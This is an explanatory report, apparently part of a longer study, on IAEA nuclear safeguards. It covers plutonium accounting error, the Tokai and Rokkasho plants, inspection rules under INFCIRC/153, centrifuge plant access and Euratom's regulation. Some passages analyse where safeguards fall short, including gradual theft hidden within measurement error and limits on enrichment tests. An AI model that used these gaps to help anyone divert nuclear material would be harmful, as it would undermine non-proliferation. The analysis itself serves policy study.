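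Plants also contain plutonium and uranium that nobody has measured. Powder and deposits, known as hold-up, cling to the inside of pipes and glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Scrap and waste are uneven mixtures, so a small sample is a poor guide to the contents of a whole drum. The IAEA recommends that operators take inventory when they have moved as much material as possible into forms and places where they can measure it well.

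For these reasons the IAEA expects some MUF at any plant that processes loose material. Over several years it should scatter around zero, positive in some periods and negative in others. A run of results with the same sign is more worrying than one large figure, because it suggests a bias, an unmeasured loss or theft. The IAEA's guide describes a plant handling highly enriched uranium where MUF stayed positive for several years. The IAEA, the state authority and the operator investigated together and found that one of the main causes was uranium in waste that nobody had measured or entered in the accounts.

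Waste can matter more than MUF in the accounts. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, a set of figures from a Japanese citizens' group, lists a MUF of 1.0 kg of plutonium for the year in one group of entries. In the same entries, operators moved 5.9 kg to "retained waste", which is stored material that they consider unrecoverable for the time being, and took 4.3 kg back out. A thief with access to the accounts could hide a larger loss in those transfers than in the MUF.

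### Plants that count and plants that measure

None of this is much of a problem at an ordinary power reactor. Fuel arrives as complete assemblies and leaves years later in the same form. The whole reactor is usually one material balance area, with stock in the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pond. Inspectors can count the assemblies and check their identities, so the expected MUF is zero and measurement error can't account for a missing assembly. Counting also works for other items that keep their identity as they move, such as AI chips.

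Uranium burns up and plutonium forms in an assembly while it is in the reactor. The operator records both changes when the fuel leaves the core or at a set time afterwards. These amounts are calculated, because the plutonium inside an intensely radioactive assembly is hard to measure. The 1,498 g in 045C8 was calculated this way, and the first chance to check it comes if a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel.

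Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it handle powders, gases and liquids, and safeguards specialists call them bulk facilities. *Unsafeguardable*, from the American non-proliferation research group NPEC, calls them the most demanding facilities for the IAEA. Many contain both bulk material and separate items. The IAEA's guide therefore shows a fuel plant divided into three areas: one for deliveries, where all the shipper/receiver differences occur; one for the process, where all the material unaccounted for (MUF) occurs; and one for finished assemblies, which inspectors can count.

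### The effect of scale

A MUF of 1.2 kg is hard to interpret without knowing how large the error could be. If the plant in the example has an overall error of 1 per cent on the 400 kg that passed through it, one standard deviation is 4 kg. If nothing had been diverted, about two thirds of results would fall within 4 kg of zero, so 1.2 kg would be quite ordinary.

To test for a loss, the IAEA must set a threshold above which MUF triggers an alarm. If the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, measurement error alone will trigger the alarm in 5 per cent of cases. A real loss equal to the threshold would go undetected half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 3.29 in all. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded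 Against Diversion?*, therefore gives the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect as 3.29 times the relative error times the throughput between inventories. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the IAEA's expected error for a whole balance at a reprocessing plant was still 1 per cent in 2001, the same as in 1990.

| Plutonium between two inventories | One standard deviation at 1% | Alarm threshold | Loss detected with 95% probability | In significant quantities of 8 kg |
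|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 kg | 1.6 kg | 2.6 kg | 5.3 kg | 0.7 |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 13 kg | 1.6 |
| 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 53 kg | 105 kg | 13 |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

*Arithmetic from the formula above.*

The last row is roughly a full year's throughput at Rokkasho. If someone there took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm in the annual balance would rise from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this point in 1990. According to Lyman, he calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho, which implies a slightly lower throughput of about 7.5 tonnes.

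The IAEA knew about the problem and once used a relaxed standard, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could actually detect. The term doesn't appear in its revised criteria of 1991, but removing it did not change what the measurements could detect. Some people described the change as a tightening of standards, while Lyman thinks it may have concealed an embarrassing weakness.

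### Shorter periods, smaller areas, seals and cameras

By this formula, the IAEA could detect smaller losses if less material passed through the plant between balances. With a 1 per cent error, it could detect the loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent probability if no more than about 243 kg of plutonium passed through in each period. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year would have to close a material balance about every 11 days. Miller proposed weekly balances, which would be enough to detect a sudden theft.

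However, a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the material inside the process while the plant keeps running. These estimates have their own errors, which the first row of the table leaves out. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a report for the US Department of Energy, describes how Tokai's reprocessing plant introduced the method only in 1991, although researchers had studied it there since 1978. One major problem was that the operator had no reliable estimates of its own measurement errors, which are needed to tell whether a monthly difference is significant.

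Frequent balances also produce more false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 50 balances a year, a plant with no missing material would set off two or three a year. The IAEA can raise the alarm threshold and miss more real losses, or it can investigate each alarm and perhaps interrupt production. Lyman would accept more false alarms, comparing them to the extra screening that airline passengers have tolerated since 2001. The comparison somewhat understates the disruption, because screening delays a passenger by minutes, while a search for a few kilograms of plutonium can close a production line.

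Gradual theft is harder to detect than sudden theft. Someone who took 160 g a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks, and each weekly loss would be a tenth of a standard deviation. Statisticians can look for a trend across many balances, and Miller hoped that weekly figures would make such tests more sensitive. But a steady theft and a slightly miscalibrated tank produce similar trends.

Smaller balance areas make it easier to search for missing material, because investigators know which part of the plant to look at. They don't reduce the error from throughput if the steps of a process follow one another, since all the plutonium still passes through every area. Each new boundary also needs a point where someone can measure what crosses it. Many operators keep separate accounts for parts of an area anyway, for their own use.

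Seals and cameras can keep an earlier measurement valid. If inspectors have measured and sealed a container of plutonium, and the seal is intact a year later, they don't need to measure it again. Cameras can show whether anyone has opened a hatch or moved a cask. INFCIRC/153 treats seals and cameras as important complements to accounting. The assurance they add can't be expressed in kilograms, so the IAEA's confidence in a large plant rests partly on calculation and partly on judgement.

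In 2001, British Nuclear Fuels, which operated the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, and officials of Euratom, the European inspectorate, declared near-real-time accountancy there "fully operational". According to Lyman, a pipe that fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks later broke and leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell. Nobody noticed for eight months. Several safety instruments were out of order, and the first warning came in March 2005, when the plant's own safeguards staff saw an unusual shipper/receiver difference. The accounts revealed the leak before the safety alarms did, but far later than a one-month detection goal would require. The company later concluded in a review that the accounting system was meant for overall balances and could not follow material in near real time. The plutonium never left the building, but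 a theft should be harder to detect than this leak, because someone would be trying to hide it.

### The 206 kilograms at Tokai

Japan's first sizeable reprocessing plant, at Tokai, belonged to a state-funded body. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plutonium extracted there since 1977 was 206 kg, or nearly 26 significant quantities, less than it should have been. According to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003), the science ministry denied that anyone could have removed the missing plutonium.

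The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not material unaccounted for (MUF). It was the accumulated gap, up to September 2002, between the amount of plutonium that power companies had calculated was in their spent fuel, using computer codes, and the amount Tokai measured. Tokai made the first measurement in a vessel called the input accountability tank, after cutting up and dissolving the fuel.

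Two months later the ministry cut the figure to 59 kg. Japan's science ministry (2003), in its report on the corrected accounts, attributes the other 147 kg to three causes:

| Cause | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Undissolved residue that staff washed off filters and sent to the liquid waste tanks, bypassing the input tank | 106 |
| Radioactive decay between the reactor and the measurement, which the accounts had ignored before 1994 | 29 |
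| Plutonium stuck to the hulls, the pieces of metal tubing left after the fuel has dissolved | 12 |
| Remaining difference | 59 |

The ministry considered the remainder, about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium the plant had processed, reasonable given the errors in calculation and measurement. It also admitted that the correction had taken too long. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. Such an error may explain some of the remaining 59 kg, but 118 kg was real plutonium in waste that had been left out of the accounts.

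Other evidence makes the largest of these explanations plausible. Ehinger and Johnson describe the same problem at a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, where undissolved particles carried unmeasured plutonium past the first accounting point and into the waste. They also report that studies of Tokai's past figures found a different bias for each type of reactor, as one would expect if the power companies' codes were at fault. The IAEA now handles this by comparing the fuel manufacturer's data with the reprocessing plant's and leaving out the reactor's calculations.

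Lyman questioned how anyone could derive such precise numbers for plutonium in hulls and liquid waste, which are among the hardest things in a plant to measure. In January 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the Agency remained confident that nothing had been diverted, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 and had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks. The remaining 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not have ruled out a diversion. The ministry's report therefore also relies on seals, cameras and inspections.

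### Dust in the plutonium fuel plant

A separate plant at Tokai, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, mixes plutonium and uranium oxides into reactor fuel. The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), also state-funded, opened it in 1988 and soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. By 1994, according to Lyman, the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium.

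This case became public in May 1994, after the Nuclear Control Institute, a group in Washington, disclosed it. Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line", a PNC spokesman told reporters. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), from WISE's anti-nuclear newsletter, quotes him and puts the amount at 154 pounds (70 kg), but mistakenly places the dust in the neighbouring reprocessing plant.

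PNC had worked with the American laboratory at Los Alamos on an instrument that measured the dust through the walls of the glove boxes, but its overall uncertainty was about 15 per cent. On 69 kg that is more than 10 kg, or over one significant quantity. Even if PNC was right about where all the material was, the IAEA could not confirm this from outside the boxes with the confidence it wanted. It asked PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and analyse it. PNC refused until newspapers reported the affair. It then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

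The two Tokai cases had different causes. At the reprocessing plant, the accounts missed plutonium that went into the waste before the first measurement. At the fuel plant, the books were probably right, but the plutonium was in places where nobody could measure it well. Seals and cameras would have helped little there, because the IAEA already had a good idea where the material was. It had no way to make the operator recover it, and it took publicity to bring that about.

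### What Rokkasho does differently

Japan Nuclear Fuel's plant at Rokkasho can process eight times as much fuel in a year as the one at Tokai. The main difference in safeguards is that the IAEA began work on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction started, whereas it had little or no say in Tokai's design. Ehinger and Johnson judge that the early attempts to retrofit safeguards at Tokai were either unusable or inadequate. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met to work out how to safeguard a plant of Rokkasho's size.

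Much of the effort went into the input tank, where Tokai's trouble had begun. Japanese engineers built a full copy of it at a demonstration site to learn how accurately it could measure. Trials of the real tank without nuclear fuel still revealed a flaw. Technicians measure the level of the solution by blowing air through thin tubes and recording the pressure, but protective sheaths around the tubes were trapping the bubbles and spoiling the readings. At the IAEA's request, the company cut the sheaths away, which was very expensive and time-consuming.

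The IAEA also took part in calibrating nearly 100 vessels, and inspectors followed three complete runs for the most important ones. A laser scanner recorded the pipes and cells in three dimensions so that inspectors could check later for changes. The experts had recommended that unattended instruments monitor the process and that a laboratory at the plant analyse samples, to avoid the delay of shipping them abroad. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the company shared the cost of the project.

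Private ownership caused at least one difficulty. The IAEA was supposed to get design information early so that it could ask for changes while they were still cheap, but the company's contracts with its builders made changes very hard. The IAEA was also partly to blame, because it could not yet say what it needed. No one could verify every feature that mattered, so inspectors set priorities and checked the less important features at random.

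Ehinger and Johnson expected success. Four years earlier, Lyman had doubted that the plant could meet the IAEA's detection goals, and noted that no report he had seen claimed it could. He objected that the IAEA had to share the laboratory with the operator, which gave the operator more opportunity to tamper with samples. He also pointed out that the system's designers named full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important condition of success. Japan can easily meet that condition, but a state that wanted to divert plutonium would not.

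Lyman is right that accounting alone cannot detect the loss of 8 kg in 8,000, and nothing in Ehinger and Johnson's report contradicts him. They argue that many imperfect measures together would make a diversion hard to hide. This is reasonable but difficult to test, because an honest plant has no diversions to detect. NPPP (2014), a non-proliferation research project at the University of Texas, gives less technical reasons why people have discussed better safeguards for decades without adopting them. It says industry opposed intrusive inspections, governments worried about sovereignty, and the measures cost money.

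Rokkasho has not yet run commercially. In August 2024, Japan Nuclear Fuel announced the plant's 27th delay since 1993, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). Under the company's January 2026 plan, summarised in the Panel's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of the 2027 fiscal year and 3.2 tonnes a year from 2030. In May, Adnkronos' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulation Authority was still reviewing the plant and that its chairman expected the review to take some time. At 3.2 tonnes a year and a 1 per cent error, the smallest loss that an annual balance could reliably detect would be about 105 kg.

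## Inspectors inside private plants and the protection of commercial secrets

At a plant the size of Rokkasho, the accounts alone could fail to show the loss of a dozen bombs' worth of plutonium, so the IAEA also has to send inspectors into the company's building. The rules for these visits come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the corrected text of INFCIRC/153, and almost all of them are addressed to the government.

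### Who goes in, and through whom

The IAEA's Director General proposes each inspector to the government, stating the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to accept or refuse and doesn't have to give a reason, so it could turn down an inspector from a country whose firms compete with its own. It can also withdraw its acceptance later, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

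When the IAEA plans a visit, it notifies the government, naming the inspectors, the plant and the dates. The state authority then tells the company. State officials may accompany the inspectors throughout, as long as they don't delay or impede them. Inspectors may not run the plant, so they have to ask the operator to open a valve or move a container. They must also avoid delaying the plant's work or affecting its safety. The IAEA's guide for national authorities (2014) covers practical matters such as opening and closing meetings, safety instructions, and what to do if problems arise during a visit. Afterwards, the IAEA reports its results to the government, not to the company.

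Inside a plant, inspectors may examine the records, measure the nuclear material independently and check that the plant's instruments work and are calibrated. They may watch staff take samples and obtain duplicates for the IAEA's own laboratories. They can bring portable instruments, but they need the government's agreement to install equipment permanently or attach seals.

### Ad hoc, routine and special inspections

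INFCIRC/153 provides for three types of inspection, which differ in purpose, in how far inspectors can go and in how much warning they give.

| | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the state's first report and later changes; identify material entering or leaving the country | Wherever the first report or related inspections indicate nuclear material; for shipments, the place the state has notified | One week; 24 hours for shipments |
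| Routine | Compare reports with records; verify the material; look into causes of MUF | Agreed strategic points, and the records | 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium above 5%; one week for others |
| Special | Verify a special report, or fill a gap when the state's information is inadequate | Further places or information, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

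Ad hoc inspections mostly take place before the IAEA and the government have settled the details for each plant. After that, inspectors normally rely on routine inspections, which give them narrower access.

The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. But it must take account of the plant's operating plans and, where practicable, tell the government roughly when to expect visits. A visa application or an airport arrival can also reveal a visit in advance. This is less of a problem for inspectors who live nearby, such as those based at the IAEA's regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto.

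Special inspections are the most intrusive and the hardest to arrange. If the IAEA thinks it needs one, it and the government must consult immediately, but the government doesn't have to agree. A dispute over access can go to the Board or to a tribunal. Each side appoints one arbitrator to the tribunal, and those two choose a third. If the Board decides that action is essential and urgent, it doesn't have to wait for the tribunal before calling on the government to act. The company takes no part in any of this, even when the dispute is about access to its own plant.

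### Strategic points and the facility attachment

A strategic point is a place in the plant where inspectors can obtain and verify information. Together, the points must supply the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. At a reactor, they would normally include the fresh fuel store and the spent fuel pond, but not the turbine hall.

The IAEA chooses a plant's material balance areas and strategic points using information from the company. The plant's designer or operator fills in a questionnaire on the plant's layout, flow of material and accounting procedures (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*). The state authority sends the answers to the IAEA, and inspectors may visit to check them before the IAEA decides. Since 1992, the IAEA's Board has expected governments to send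 preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a plant or authorise its construction.

The results go into the facility attachment, which specifies the accounting areas, the strategic points, the records and the places for any cameras and seals. Facility attachments are part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, which the IAEA and the government should try to bring into force within 90 days of the main agreement. The two parties can change these documents without amending the agreement. The European Commission (1979) described a set for Britain that opened with rules for calculating the amount of inspection.

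The company and the IAEA both have reasons to finish the attachment. Until it exists, inspectors on ad hoc visits may go wherever the first report indicates nuclear material. Once it is finished, the company knows which areas it will have to open, and the IAEA has a detailed plan that it can hold the government to. However, the plan assumes normal conditions, so it is least useful when something unusual happens. The government may also ask for tighter limits on access in unusual circumstances. It must then make an arrangement that still lets the IAEA do its job, and the Director General reports the arrangement to the Board.

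### The ceiling on routine inspection

Paragraph 80 sets the limit on inspection that the industrial states had wanted, measured in "man-days", or person-days. One inspector at a plant on one day counts as a person-day even if the visit lasts an hour, and 300 person-days make a person-year.

For plants other than reactors and sealed stores, the ceiling depends on the stock or the annual throughput, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. This unit counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapon use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. For example, 1,000 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium is 1,000,000 kg × 0.04², or 1,600 effective kilograms. The same weight of natural uranium counts as 100.

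| Plant | Calculation | Ceiling in person-days a year | Person-days per effective kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | one sixth of 300 | 50 | – |
| Plutonium plant, 100 effective kg | 30 × √100 = 300, raised to the minimum | 450 | 4.5 |
| Plutonium plant, 1,000 effective kg | 30 × √1,000 | 949 | 0.95 |
| Plutonium plant, 8,000 effective kg | 30 × √8,000 | 2,683 | 0.34 |
| Fuel plant, 1,000 tonnes of 4% uranium | 100 + 0.4 × 1,600 | 740 | 0.46 |

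*Arithmetic from paragraph 80. The square-root rule covers plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, for which the ceiling is never below 450.*

INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections of a plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium to 949 person-days a year, enough for two or three inspectors to be there every day. Some online copies have lost the square root sign from the formula, which would make the limit 30,000 person-days. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year.

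The IAEA must keep routine inspection to the minimum that works, even when the ceilings allow more. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it decides how often to visit partly based on its goals for timely detection. The goal for spent fuel is three months, which suggests about four visits a year to a reactor. Two inspectors could spend six days there on each visit and stay within 50 person-days a year. The ceilings add up to a national total for each type of plant, so the IAEA can spend more time at one reactor and less at another. A government that thinks the IAEA is inspecting one company too much can ask for consultations.

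The ceiling on inspection days rises with the square root of a plant's throughput, which favours the owners of large plants. When a plutonium plant's throughput rises from 1,000 kg to 8,000 kg, the ceiling rises less than threefold, but the amount that could go missing unnoticed rises eightfold if the measurement error stays at 1 per cent. Inspectors therefore have fewer days per kilogram at the plants where accounting is weakest. The IAEA and a government may agree to raise the ceiling if the Board finds this reasonable.

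### How the agreement protects a firm's secrets

Under paragraph 5, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets that it learns through safeguards. It may not pass this information to any government, organisation or other person. It may, however, give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as far as necessary. It can publish summary figures for a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the country agrees. The exception for the Board might worry a company, because the Board's members are governments, and some of them own or support the company's competitors.

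The IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets predates the NPT and appears in its earlier rules for safeguarding individual plants, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces. Those rules also barred the IAEA from asking a state to stop running a plant unless the Board explicitly decided to. Britain's Additional Protocol (UK government, 2024) adds "technological" secrets to those the IAEA must protect.

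Inspectors cannot forget what they have seen, so other provisions limit what they learn in the first place. Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs. If a government regards a design as particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the government's premises. The government then does not have to send a copy to Vienna, but it must keep the design available in case the IAEA wants to see it again.

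Paragraph 46(b)(iv) allows a government to request a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Suppose a fuel company has a secret way of pressing uranium powder into pellets. Inspectors could measure the powder that enters the pressing room and the pellets and scrap that leave it, without seeing the presses. Imai described the fuel cycle in a similar way in 1971, as a series of blocks with inspectors working between them.

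Keeping inspectors out of a room works well if staff can empty it at stocktaking or otherwise show what is in it. If material builds up inside, as the plutonium dust did at Tokai, inspectors see a growing amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) but can't look for the cause. They would probably want to go in, and the company would have to choose between revealing its process and leaving its government to explain the missing material.

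Other rules protect the company's time and money. The IAEA may inspect material before export or when a customer unpacks it, but must not delay the shipment or the unpacking. The IAEA pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors request, and for extraordinary expenses it has agreed to cover. Otherwise, the IAEA and the government each pay their own costs, and national rules determine how much of the government's share the company pays. The agreement also extends any nuclear accident insurance available under national law to the IAEA and its officials.

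Most of these protections depend on the government. It decides which designs are sensitive, requests the special area and objects to inspectors. If an inspector leaked a company's secrets, the agreement would not give the company a claim, so the company would have to persuade its government to act. Paragraph 17 covers claims between the government and the IAEA, and inspectors have legal immunity in their official work. The company's documents also pass through its government before reaching the IAEA, and regulators such as the US NRC have their own rules for proprietary data.

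### Why centrifuge plants were the hard case

These protections were hardest to maintain at gas centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium in rows of connected machines called cascades. Companies want to keep their centrifuge designs secret from competitors, and governments want to keep them from other countries that could use them to make bomb material. But inspectors have to know whether the cascades are making reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium.

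The ordinary safeguards rules suit enrichment plants badly. A plant that declares only uranium enriched below 5 per cent has the same ceiling on routine inspections as a fuel factory, and the IAEA must give it a week's notice of an announced routine inspection. Both rules depend on the enrichment level the plant declares, although it could enrich uranium further. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. A plant with a capacity of a million units a year does that much work in about two days. Its staff would first have to rearrange the cascades or pass the uranium through them more than once, but a week's notice could still give them time to hide the evidence.

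In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), Gordon, Stewart and colleagues worked out how inspectors could check a centrifuge plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. They thought the most important task was to confirm that the plant could not be making highly enriched uranium. Some signs of such production would be visible only inside the process buildings, such as an undeclared point for feeding in or withdrawing uranium, or changes to the cascades.

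Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of measurement methods, access arrangements and objectives, judged 84 practicable and narrowed these to ten possible strategies. Under one option, inspectors would stay outside the sensitive area while plant staff carried sealed instruments around the hall. The IAEA would then need to confirm remotely where each instrument was and whether staff were using it properly. They called this the most technically difficult approach and thought it might not be practicable.

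Their comparison also shows why instruments alone would not be enough. Radiation monitors could help detect highly enriched uranium, but among the methods they selected, only visual inspection could check whether the equipment matched the declared design. They thought an instrument combined with visual inspection might meet all their objectives. They based these early judgements partly on preliminary calculations and did not test the strategies at a working plant.

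### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

By then the disagreement had reached the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, part of Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had jointly founded. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, includes the recollections of Demetrius, an IAEA official who dealt with the matter. He recalls that when the IAEA asked to enter, it was refused, and "all hell breaks loose". Inspectors could work outside the halls, but he says they could give no assurance from there that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

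The oral history doesn't explain the legal basis for the refusal. If Almelo had no facility attachment yet, ad hoc access should have extended to places with nuclear material, including working centrifuges, which contain uranium gas. The IAEA had a strong legal argument, but its inspectors could not enter without the Dutch government's cooperation.

The three partners in Urenco, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, also disagreed with each other. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses declassified government papers to show that disputes, especially over inspectors' access, held up a common approach for more than a decade. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would settle a facility attachment for Almelo on its own, against their positions. All three governments had an interest in Urenco's secrets, but only the Netherlands had to answer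 to the IAEA for this plant. Walker concedes that the partnership arguably slowed the search for a solution at Almelo, but he thinks its non-proliferation value, together with the access that the three eventually accepted, was worth more than a separate Dutch deal.

The solution came from talks called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, after the six countries that had the technology: Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Australia and the United States. The IAEA and Euratom also took part. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that the project began in November 1980 and that, after two and a half years, the participants chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" for commercial plants in NPT states. Menzel led the American delegation, so he is not a neutral judge, but the approach did end the deadlock over whether inspectors could go in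 at all.

Under this approach, inspectors may enter the cascade halls without prior notice, but only a limited number of times. They do the rest of their work outside the halls, where they can weigh and sample the cylinders that carry uranium in and out. In later practice, plants have had about two hours to open the hall after inspectors ask, which is long enough for staff to cover sensitive parts but probably too short to undo major changes to the piping.

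The participants also restricted what inspectors could measure inside. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, an American conference paper from the 1980s, they recommended a "go/no-go" test of the uranium gas. A detector outside the pipe picks up gamma rays and shows only whether the product is below 20 per cent uranium-235. This reveals much less about the cascade's performance than a precise reading would, without showing how the centrifuges work. The project also concluded that the same approach should apply to every country with the technology, so that no company would face more intrusive inspections than its foreign competitors. Japan had asked for such equal treatment in 1970.

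However, a cascade secretly producing uranium enriched to 19 per cent would pass the 20 per cent test, even though reaching 19 per cent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Inspectors would have to detect this by other means, such as measuring the cylinders, but those measurements would not reveal uranium that the plant had never declared. Durst and colleagues list later additions that help, including continuous enrichment monitors and swipe samples, which inspectors take by wiping surfaces to collect traces of uranium.

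### Cost and leaks against limits

Companies had good reason to worry about secrets, since a leaked centrifuge design can't be made secret again. In the best-known leak, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, took centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor on the project that built Almelo. An engineer with access to drawings learns far more than an inspector with a go/no-go detector. No comparable theft by an IAEA inspector is publicly known, although a company might not disclose one. The evidence supports limiting what inspectors measure and photograph much more than it supports keeping them out.

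The complaint about cost is stronger. Plant staff have to escort inspectors, prepare the records, and stop or slow production for stocktaking. The most expensive demands tend to be those made after a plant has been built, as with the sheaths in Rokkasho's input tank. Durst and colleagues suggest planning for safeguards early. They also suggest that the operator and the IAEA could share instruments for weighing and tracking cylinders, which would spare the company a second set. However, sharing makes tampering easier, so the IAEA must still be able to verify the readings independently, which reduces the saving.

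Inspectors complain that a government can influence almost every limit on them. It supplies the design information, negotiates the facility attachment and can reject an inspector it finds too thorough. Some of this is unavoidable in an agreement between states. But the inspection ceilings and notice periods also depend on what the government has declared, so inspections are least effective when the government lies. The Hexapartite solution partly corrected this for centrifuge plants, because inspectors on an unannounced visit check what the machines are doing, regardless of what was declared.

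The IAEA acknowledges that its safeguards system focused mainly on declared material and activities until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which Iraq ran while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. More person-days at Iraq's declared sites, or more strategic points inside them, would not by themselves have led inspectors to undeclared ones. Governments later agreed to wider access through the Additional Protocol. The limits in INFCIRC/153 are mostly reasonable for an ordinary private plant that its government has declared. The square-root ceiling is harder to defend, because it gives inspectors the least time per kilogram at the largest plutonium plants.

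## National and regional inspectorates between operators and the IAEA

IAEA inspectors have few inspection days per kilogram of nuclear material at the largest plants, so it matters how much checking others have already done. In the European Union, Argentina, Brazil and Japan, regional or national inspectorates also visit plants and measure the material. The IAEA has to decide how far it can rely on their work.

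### Two levels of assurance

An IAEA *Bulletin* article from the 1970s distinguishes two levels of assurance that a national system can provide. At level I, the state authority checks that operators can account for and control their material, and in some countries it tests their performance from time to time. At level II, it continuously verifies that the accounts and controls at each plant have actually worked. Most national systems provided only level I assurance.

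At a fuel plant, a level I inspector might read the procedure for weighing uranium powder and ask when staff last calibrated the scales. A level II inspector would also weigh some of the drums, send samples to a laboratory and compare the results with the ledger. IAEA inspectors do much the same, so the IAEA and a level II authority have to coordinate their visits to avoid doing the same work twice.

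The IAEA's Board agreed that, in return for level II assurance, the Agency could aim to detect only larger losses in that state and verify physical inventories less often than the state authority did. The state authority took on the stricter targets, but measurement error limited these too. According to the article, a national system can't aim to detect a loss smaller than two standard deviations of its measurement error. With a 1 per cent error, that is 8 kg of plutonium at a plant that handles 400 kg between inventories, and 160 kg at one that handles 8,000 kg. An authority that wanted to detect smaller losses would have to take inventories more often or divide the plant into smaller areas, and pay for the extra inspection.

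Negotiators largely decided the size of the gap between the two sets of targets, since nobody had calculated how much a stricter national system improved the IAEA's own findings. The IAEA now uses the same significant quantities for every state, so a state with a strong inspectorate benefits mainly from fewer IAEA inspection days.

The IAEA couldn't concede much more, because it has to detect diversion by the state, and a national inspectorate is part of that state. Under the scheme in the article, the IAEA observes national inspectors, which helps it judge how effective they are. It also makes enough measurements of its own to detect the losses it is responsible for detecting. If the national system falls short, the IAEA may raise its effort up to the level it applies in states with only level I assurance.

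### Companies under Euratom's rules

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs the largest inspectorate that aims at level II. It was founded in 1958, a decade before the NPT, and includes all 27 EU countries. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, and its safeguards rules bind companies directly, without needing national legislation.

Euratom Regulation 302/2005 applied for twenty years, until the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced it on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025), a 2022 evaluation found that the old rules worked but were becoming less effective, mostly because the industry and its technology had changed. Operators have used new questionnaires on plant design since December 2025 but will keep the old report formats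 until October 2028. A statement published by the Council of the EU says that the Commission's 2005 guidelines will continue to guide operators until the Commission adopts new ones.

The regulation covers much of the same ground as a comprehensive safeguards agreement but places the duties on different parties.

| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Euratom regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The state | The operator |
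| Deadline for stock changes | 30 days after the end of the month | 15 days after the end of the month |
| Rules for one plant | Facility attachment, agreed between the IAEA and the state | Commission decision addressed to the operator |
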